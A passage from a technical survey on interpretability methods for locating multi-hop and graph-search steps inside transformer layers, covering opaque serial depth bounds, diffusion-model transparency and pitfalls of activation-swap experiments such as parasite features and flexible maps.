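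Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many loosely relevant facts at several token positions, and later attention layers pick out the ones that fit. To test this, they replaced single activations with ones from a run in which noise had garbled the subject's name, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They conclude that early recall of facts needed later in the chain helps select the answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains. For such questions, it would be a mistake to assign hop 1 to one group of layers and hop 2 to the next, even though that schedule fits many two-hop questions.

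Shortcuts are a problem for all these counts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because that is a common answer, or because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

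A stricter approach is to use invented facts, which the models can't have seen before. In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is good evidence that they can take two hops internally. They failed to combine two invented facts, but this failure is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning might store both new facts in the same layers, leaving no later copy for the second hop, but the experiment doesn't show where they are stored. Balesni and colleagues also warn that artificial training setups can produce failures that wouldn't occur in models trained the usual way.

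### Llama in a building with a lobby

In these questions the model has to recall the edges from its weights. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead described a graph in the prompt. It was a tree of rooms, two steps deep, starting from a lobby. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer yes or no when asked whether a path led from the lobby to a goal room.

The researchers hypothesized that each layer of Llama 3.1 70B visits one node or one pair of nodes. For each layer, they computed the inner product between the activation vectors of every two room tokens and took the pair with the highest value as the edge that the layer visited. They compared the resulting sequence with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could explore the tree, and gave credit for steps in the right order even if other layers came in between. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first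 search and 24% matched depth-first search.

From layer 4 onward, the similarities among room tokens changed little from one layer to the next (scores above 0.95), with no jumps that might mark the end of a search step. The final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and more to the wrong path in three. Its attention to the goal peaked at layers 13 and 14 and shifted to the correct response around layer 19. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model probably follows something like a learned policy that gradually directs attention to the right path, rather than searching exhaustively.

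The mismatch is evidence against one alignment, in which each layer visits the edge whose two rooms have the most similar vectors, but it is much weaker evidence against other ways to search. Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs from the goal and writes each node it finds at the final token position, so a method that compares room tokens with each other would probably miss the climb. Breadth-first search also doesn't need to visit one edge per layer, because attention can reach all the rooms one hop away at the same time.

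Another difficulty is that this tree takes only two steps to search. Most of the 32 layers would therefore perform no search step even if the model searched the tree perfectly, yet the method extracts an edge from every layer. The low scores would be more informative if the same method had first recovered the search in a network whose algorithm is known. The evidence for a learned policy is also indirect, since a model that searched would probably attend more to the correct path too.

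### One step per written token

A model that runs out of layers can write down where it has got to and continue from there. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how a two-layer transformer does this. Their tasks update a state with one input at a time, sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), as in the toggled light from the section on depth. The prompt lists the inputs x₁ to x_L, followed by an end marker at position L + 1, and the model writes s₁ to s_L. To write sₜ, it goes through these steps:

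1. The current token contains the last state, sₜ₋₁, and its own position, L + t. (For the first step, the end marker stands in for the starting state.)
2. Attention in layer 1 finds the end marker and copies its position, L + 1.
3. The MLP in layer 1 computes (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1 = t.
4. Attention in layer 2 reads position t and copies xₜ.
5. The MLP in layer 2 computes F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), and the model writes the result as the next token.

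Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The end marker is at position 5. After the model has written s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1, the current token is at position 7. The subtraction gives 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so layer 2 fetches x₃ = 1. The new state is 0, because there have been two 1s so far.

Cabannes and colleagues call the attention pattern in steps 2 and 4 an iteration head. The pattern appeared when they trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of up to 32 inputs, and it was almost the same for all inputs. They also trained a model to copy its inputs, then retrained only the last MLP on the odd-or-even task, and the model reached 100% accuracy. This suggests that the attention layers only fetch sₜ₋₁ and xₜ, while the rule F is in the last MLP.

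This model performs every step in the same two layers, and the number of tokens written so far indicates which step it is on. A deeper model could still carry out several steps before writing each token.

A path search needs a different lookup, because the next edge depends on the node just written rather than on a count. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction performs this lookup, and its search state includes the whole written trace. One search step may also take more than one token. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B to carry out six graph algorithms one action at a time, with the complete current state written in the prompt. A single breadth-first action lists all the newly discovered neighbours that join the queue.

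Written steps are easier to match to a search than activations are, but Eberle and colleagues point out that written reasoning can be unrelated to how the model reaches its answer. The connection is easy to check in the iteration head. If we change s₂ from 1 to 0 in the example and let the model continue, every later state should flip.

### Opaque serial depth

A reader can inspect a language model's computation at each token it writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between two such readable points. They treat the model as a circuit whose gates each do one small operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point. A different circuit might compute the same function with less depth, so the definition uses the shallowest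 circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The simplest choice is the network's own arithmetic. Adding n numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, so a sum of four counts as 2. In one of their examples, a small network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

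- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the activation function, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The bound is 9. The researchers did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that does it automatically:

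| Model | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These bounds are for the longest input each model accepts. Input length has little effect, since doubling it adds only 20 to the 27B model's bound. The program's figures are 27 to 29% higher because it misses simplifications, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it separately.

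The result depends heavily on which nodes count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before training. A node counts as readable if pretraining taught it to produce something like human text or code, its possible outputs haven't since grown to include other things (such as raw activation vectors), and nobody has modified the model to treat the node's tokens as a code for another kind of data. Written reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable under this rule.

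They also let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, this gives a depth of about

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 to the depth. Among open-weight models that write out their reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Looping or reasoning in activations multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of loops or hidden reasoning steps. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' depths, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computation graphs of OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

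### A model that revises its whole text at once

Text diffusion models refine many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, starts with a block of 256 random tokens, called the canvas. Each denoising step is one pass through the network that updates the whole canvas, keeping tokens the model is confident about and replacing uncertain ones with random tokens. Every position on the canvas can attend to every other.

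Between steps, the model passes on the tokens and, for each position, a vector. The vector is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each token. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that this information is readable:

| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
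|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate state is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure is for the maximum of 48 denoising steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which reduces the depth to about a third.

To decide which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the information the vectors could carry. They kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position, or of the tokens with a probability above 0.03. Both versions performed as well as the original on coding, maths and science benchmarks. The researchers then examined the kept tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Most tokens above the threshold were guesses at the final token in the same position or a nearby one, or were close in meaning to it. The eight most likely tokens often included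 arbitrary ones, because the other seven mean little when the model is nearly certain of one. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but Engels and colleagues stress that other training methods could make the intermediate state much harder to read.

Later tokens on a diffusion model's canvas can influence earlier ones, and Engels and colleagues report initial evidence of such non-chronological reasoning. The model could therefore write the goal end of a path first and fill in the start several denoising steps later. An alignment would have to give the denoising step, layer and canvas position of each search step, much as the alignment for the Sokoban agent gives the move, tick and layer.

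### Why the bound doesn't count search steps

A unit of serial depth is much smaller than a search step. A layer that follows one edge would count as 82 in the example above, as would a layer that does nothing useful. Some of the depth comes from operations that have little to do with reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to long chains of calculations that each take very little compute, and call this a flaw in their definition. Of the two largest Gemma 4 models, the 26B model unexpectedly has the higher figure, at 21,235 compared with 13,750 for the 31B model.

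A bound also describes what the architecture allows, and a trained model may use only a little of that. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives a depth bound of about 2,500 for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, with an input of 8,192 tokens. Yet on Liu and colleagues' questions, the model failed about 41% of the time to combine two facts that it could recall separately. If Biran and colleagues are right, it has enough layers for the second hop but doesn't store the necessary fact in the right ones.

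The bound doesn't limit search distance either, because it limits how many operations can depend on one another in sequence, and a search that joins paths in parallel needs far fewer of those than it has hops. In the most efficient path merging, the distance covered is one hop after the first layer and doubles at each later layer, so 12 layers cover 2,048 hops. At 82 per layer, their depth is only 984. For the same reason, training a model to do several written reasoning steps in one pass leaves the bound unchanged, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, although each pass then does more of the search.

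## How to test where in the network a search step happens

Depth limits how much search a network could do, but only experiments on the trained network can show which steps it performs and where. Most of the studies above use only one or two kinds of test, but it often takes several kinds together to tell two plausible schedules apart.

### The procedure

1. Write the schedule down as predictions before looking at any results. For each step t, name the layer or loop, the token position and the state that should be there.
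2. Build pairs of inputs for which swapping a state should produce an answer that neither input gives by itself.
3. Fill in a grid with a row for each step and a column for each layer. In the cell for step t and layer ℓ, assume that the state Zₜ sits at the site after layer ℓ, make the swaps, and record how often the network gives the predicted answer.
4. Check the links between steps. Swap the state for step t and see whether the state for step t+1 changes as predicted, at its own site.
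5. Vary the path length, and check that the answer arrives at the predicted layer.
6. Cut or add layers or loops, and predict beforehand which path lengths will fail.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* contains a grid of this kind for the addition X + Y + Z in GPT-2 small. The grid covers seven quantities (each number, each sum of two numbers and the total) at each of the 12 layers. In the middle layers, X + Y scored higher than X + Z and Y + Z, probably because GPT-2 reads text from left to right and can't use Z when it processes Y.

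*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable. A schedule is a claim about where each search step happens, so each of its cells needs a definite site.

### An eight-hop path under two schedules

Suppose a network has eight layers and every position can read every other. It is given a graph in which each node has at most one outgoing edge, and it has to name the node eight hops from the start node. The base graph has two chains, 0→1→2→…→9 and 10→11→12→…→19. The start node is 0, so the answer is 8.

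Under the first schedule, the network moves one hop per layer, and the final position holds the node ℓ hops from the start after layer ℓ. Under the second, it doubles its jumps, as in Sanford and colleagues' construction. The landing places stored at each node's token, and the one for the start stored at the final position, are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops on after layers 1 to 4. Layers 5 to 8 then leave the answer alone. (A real network would probably also need a layer or two to read in the edges.)

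The source graph uses the same 20 nodes and the same start, but its first chain is 0→11→13→12→14→6→16→1→3→9, so its answer is 3. We take the vector at the final position from the source run, insert it into the base run after the same layer, and let the network finish:

| Swap after layer | State inserted, one hop per layer | Predicted answer | State inserted, doubling | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
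| 1 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 18 |
| 2 | 13 | 19 | 13 | 19 |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 14 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Layer 3 is the first layer at which the schedules predict different answers. A network that moves one hop per layer has taken three hops in the source graph, to 12, and takes the other five in the base graph to reach 17. A network that doubles its total hops with each layer has taken four, to 14, and its next jump adds four more to reach 18. If the network still answers 8, the final position had no effect or held only what the two prompts share, such as the start node. If it answers 3, the final position already held the answer.

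Both prompts should list their edges with the starting nodes in the same order. Otherwise, a failed swap would be as hard to interpret as Sesodia and colleagues' swaps between different cycles, where the state may have recorded a position in the edge list.

A second patch, at a different position, tests whether other positions have already worked out the middle of the path, which a search from the start alone doesn't require. The source graph's other chain begins 10→4→15→7→18→2. Suppose we replace the token for node 4 after layer 3. Under doubling, this token now stores the node four hops ahead in the source graph, which is 2. The final position copies it in layer 4, so the answer is 2. With one hop per layer, the token supplies only the edge 4→15. The final position reads it in layer 5 and takes three more hops in the base graph, so the answer is 18.

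To check the link between steps, we return to the first swap and look at the final position one layer later, after layer 4. It should hold 13 under the first schedule and 18 under the second. We can then put the original base vector back there, and the answer should return to 8. If it doesn't, some of the state left the final position during layer 4 and reached the output by another route, so the final position wasn't the only place that held it.

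Changing the path length tests the schedule without swaps. Going from four hops to eight should move the answer from layer 4 to layer 8 under the first schedule, but only from layer 3 to layer 4 under doubling. An intermediate readout after layer 4 should therefore give the correct answer to four-hop questions under both schedules, but to eight-hop questions only under doubling.

Removing layer 6 should make the network fail eight-hop questions under the first schedule but not under the second. A correct answer after the removal is more informative than a failure, because the network may fail for other reasons: layer 6 may do something else that the output needs, or the later layers may not handle inputs they never received in training. If a newly trained four-layer network solves eight-hop questions, it must cover more than one hop per layer, but the eight-layer network may still cover only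 one.

The natural test for a looped network is to add loops. If the network moves one hop per loop, it should be able to answer 12-hop questions in 12 loops. But many trained networks fail on paths longer than those they trained on, however they divide hops among loops, so comparing path lengths within the training range gives clearer evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and it can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first. In the example, the edge list determines every node on the path, so a powerful enough probe could compute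 the node five hops from the start before the network has done any search.

The third condition suggests probing the network on inputs it gets wrong, which studies of search could do more often. Suppose the network wrongly answers 9 on the base graph because it skipped a node in layer 3. If the claimed schedule is right, the state should be 4 after layer 3 and 5 after layer 4, instead of 3 and 4. A probe that still gives 3 and 4 has probably computed the correct path from the input, since the network followed a different one.

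An intermediate readout depends on its decoder, and in several of Sesodia and colleagues' runs it missed nodes that probes could read. In a doubling network, the readout might show nodes 1, 2, 4 and 8 after successive layers, or nothing useful until layer 4. The second pattern would look much like that of a network that had memorised the answer. Readouts are therefore better for choosing which cells of the grid to test than for filling them in.

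Interventions test whether the network uses a piece of information, but they can succeed for the wrong reason. Swapping activations between two runs may create activations that no natural input produces, and the network may respond to them through pathways that normally do nothing. *Parasite Features* describes the debate about this problem. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that a swap can combine two directions, one that distinguishes inputs but doesn't affect the output and one that is normally dormant but can affect the output. In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that a swap isn't misleading just because it changes directions that later layers ignore.

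Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguish between harmless departures from natural activations and departures that activate hidden pathways. To check a search step, we can compare the vectors after the swap with those from ordinary runs, both at the swapped site and in the next layer. If the vectors after the swap are far from anything the network normally produces, the result in that grid cell needs other support. Even if they are close, the swap may have moved the network to a state that is natural for some inputs but not for the ones being tested.

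### The objection from flexible maps

An alignment between a network and an algorithm may come from the map that translates activations into states, rather than from how the network computes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if these maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. Their result applies to interchange interventions.

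Two of the assumptions explain why. Each layer's activations must identify the input uniquely, and for every possible output, each layer must have some activation that produces it. A flexible map can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's state itself, and this computed state is treated as the one found in the network. After a swap, the map can convert the mixed state back into an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer.

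In the eight-hop example, the activations after layer 1 still determine the whole graph, so such a map could recover the node five hops from the start there, whether or not the network has computed it yet. The proof assumes that the order of the algorithm's variables can fit the order of the network's layers, which rules out some schedules but still allows many false ones.

This problem also appears in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps fell substantially in the third layer for two of the three algorithms they tested, which seems to show where the network holds the intermediate comparisons. With flexible maps, the accuracy for those algorithms was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave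 evidence about location.

They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate variable records which name is repeated. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

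Two results limit the objection. The flexible maps failed when the test names differed from the training names. And one algorithm, which copies the first object before doing anything else, stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible maps were too small for that algorithm. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

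The usual reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers debated the same question about probes and never settled it.

Geiger and colleagues include this restriction in their definition, so a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. One of their examples shows why the choice matters. A circuit receives four bits and computes whether the first two are equal, then gives its final answer, which is whether the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. It never computes whether the last two bits are equal, but this can be worked out from its two results. A reversible relabelling therefore turns the circuit into one that makes both comparisons before it answers.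 In the same way, we could describe a network that reaches its answer in one merge as having taken a step in between. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied through generalization and prediction.

Search lets us restrict the map in a way that many other tasks don't. If every search step applies the same update, the network may store the current node in the same way at each step, especially if it is looped. We could therefore train one map on step 3 and use it unchanged for steps 4 to 7. A map that had only memorised how to produce the right answers after step 3 would be unlikely to work for the later steps. Failure would be less informative, because an untied network may store each state differently. The test graphs should have node labels, path lengths and edge orders that were not used to train the map.

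### Parasite features

Linear maps can mislead too. Let h_b and h_s be the vectors at a site in the base and source runs. Swapping one coordinate after a linear map changes the base vector to

h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w,

where the swap reads the difference between the runs along the direction r and writes it along w. If the map is a rotation, r and w are the same. A more general linear map can choose them separately, so it can read one feature and write another, even if the network never connects the two.

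*Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature. The researchers demonstrated it with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. They applied a rotation, followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, to a model that handles gender and number normally. The map read the subject's gender and used it to change the verb, and the swaps worked. The paper also proves that parasites can arise with rotations alone, though under stricter conditions.

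The second case is closer to locating a step in an algorithm. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it has to carry a one. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well at layer 20. The researchers ran three checks that suggest it is a parasite:

- They removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy on additions was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The model may have compensated for the loss, so this check isn't conclusive.
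- They moved the activations around within the subspace. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a direction at right angles to it changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the number of a sentence's subject, the inputs lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms.
- They trained maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other amount up to 9, instead of 10. Every one of these false rules worked at least 96.6% of the time.

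The third check is the easiest to adapt to a schedule. If the network takes one hop per layer, the layer 3 swap in the eight-hop example should produce the node five hops on from the inserted state. We would train a second map of the same kind to produce the node six hops on. If the second map also succeeds, the first map's success is only weak evidence about the schedule.

Tests with a yes-or-no answer, or a choice between two branches, are especially vulnerable to parasites, because a parasite requires only one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that pushes the output one way or the other. In the eight-hop test, the right answer after a swap depends on the edges of the base graph, and a fixed push along one direction can't adjust to those edges. This makes a parasite less likely but doesn't rule one out.

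### Merging steps can hide a wrong schedule

Describing an algorithm in coarser steps makes the description easier for a network to satisfy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* includes the extreme case, a causal model that adds all three numbers in a single step. This model passed every swap at all 12 layers, including the early layers, where GPT-2 had not yet added anything. The swapped site was a 256-dimensional subspace spread over all the token positions, large enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer, so moving it from one run to another moved the source run's answer with it.

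The same thing happens if we treat an eight-hop search as one step from the start to the answer. If we swap enough of any layer, the network gives the source's answer, whatever schedule it follows. A description with two steps is only slightly better, because "four hops by the end of layer 4, eight by the end of layer 8" fits both schedules in the table.

Testing only some of the steps has a similar effect. Suppose researchers check the claim of one hop per layer at steps 1, 2 and 8. A network that doubles the number of hops it has covered at each layer would pass all three tests, because the two schedules predict the same answers after layers 1, 2 and 8, but it would fail at layers 3 to 7. Passing the three tests can support a coarse description of the network, but not the finer claim of one hop per layer. A perfect score is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the researchers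 tested separately, which ones, and how wide a range of layers they allowed for each. For this example, a useful report might be "seven of eight steps tested, each at a single layer".

### Schedules that hold for only some inputs

If 70% of the swaps succeed in one cell of the grid, the schedule may be roughly right for every input, exactly right for most inputs, or wrong but often giving the same result as the right one. *Combining Causal Models* addresses this ambiguity by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. For addition, the researchers swapped activations between pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. For each candidate algorithm, they then looked for a large group of inputs within which the swaps nearly always worked. They assigned the remaining inputs to the single-step model, which always passes.

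This gives two numbers to report together, the accuracy of the swaps and the share of inputs that have an explanation with some internal structure. In one comparison on a Boolean logic task, no single algorithm accounted for more than half of the inputs at 100% accuracy, while a combination of two accounted for 75%. However, sorting inputs by whether the swaps worked can make a poor schedule look perfect on the inputs that remain.

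Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, group those whose swaps work in both directions, and then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the grouping reflects something about the inputs and not just swaps that worked by chance.

In one test, Gemma 2 2B reads a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and has to identify who filled a particular cup. The hypothesis was that the model first represents the position of the relevant statement in the list. Swaps between pairs of inputs worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The inputs that fit the hypothesis were mostly those about the first three statements and the last one. Selecting new inputs by that rule raised the accuracy to 90%, and selecting them by features of the model's activations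 raised it to 98%.

A wrong claim about what a site holds can still score fairly well. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r" and found a site in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with 78% accuracy. But the swaps worked mainly on inputs where "p and q" was false, and the answer on those inputs is r, so the site held r rather than the final answer. They then applied the same method to "p and q" and found the earlier site where the model holds p, which gave them the whole order of computation.

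For a search, path length is the obvious way to sort inputs, since Brinkmann and colleagues' network changes its schedule after five edges. The grid should then have a version for each length. If the cause of a change in schedule isn't known in advance, swaps between inputs can reveal it. Suppose a network goes one hop per layer on some eight-hop graphs and doubles on others, and the patched position doesn't determine which it does. If we move the state after layer 3 from a doubling run into a one-hop run, the inserted node is four hops along its path and the base run adds five more. In the example this gives 19, which neither schedule predicts. Swaps would work within each group but fail between groups, and averaging over all pairs would hide this.

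Li and colleagues note that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and that large groups of well-explained inputs may be harder to find when several variables interact. A schedule for an eight-hop search has eight states, each depending on the one before. An input might fit the schedule at step 3 but not at step 5, so the share of inputs that fit at every step can be much smaller than the share that fit at any single step.
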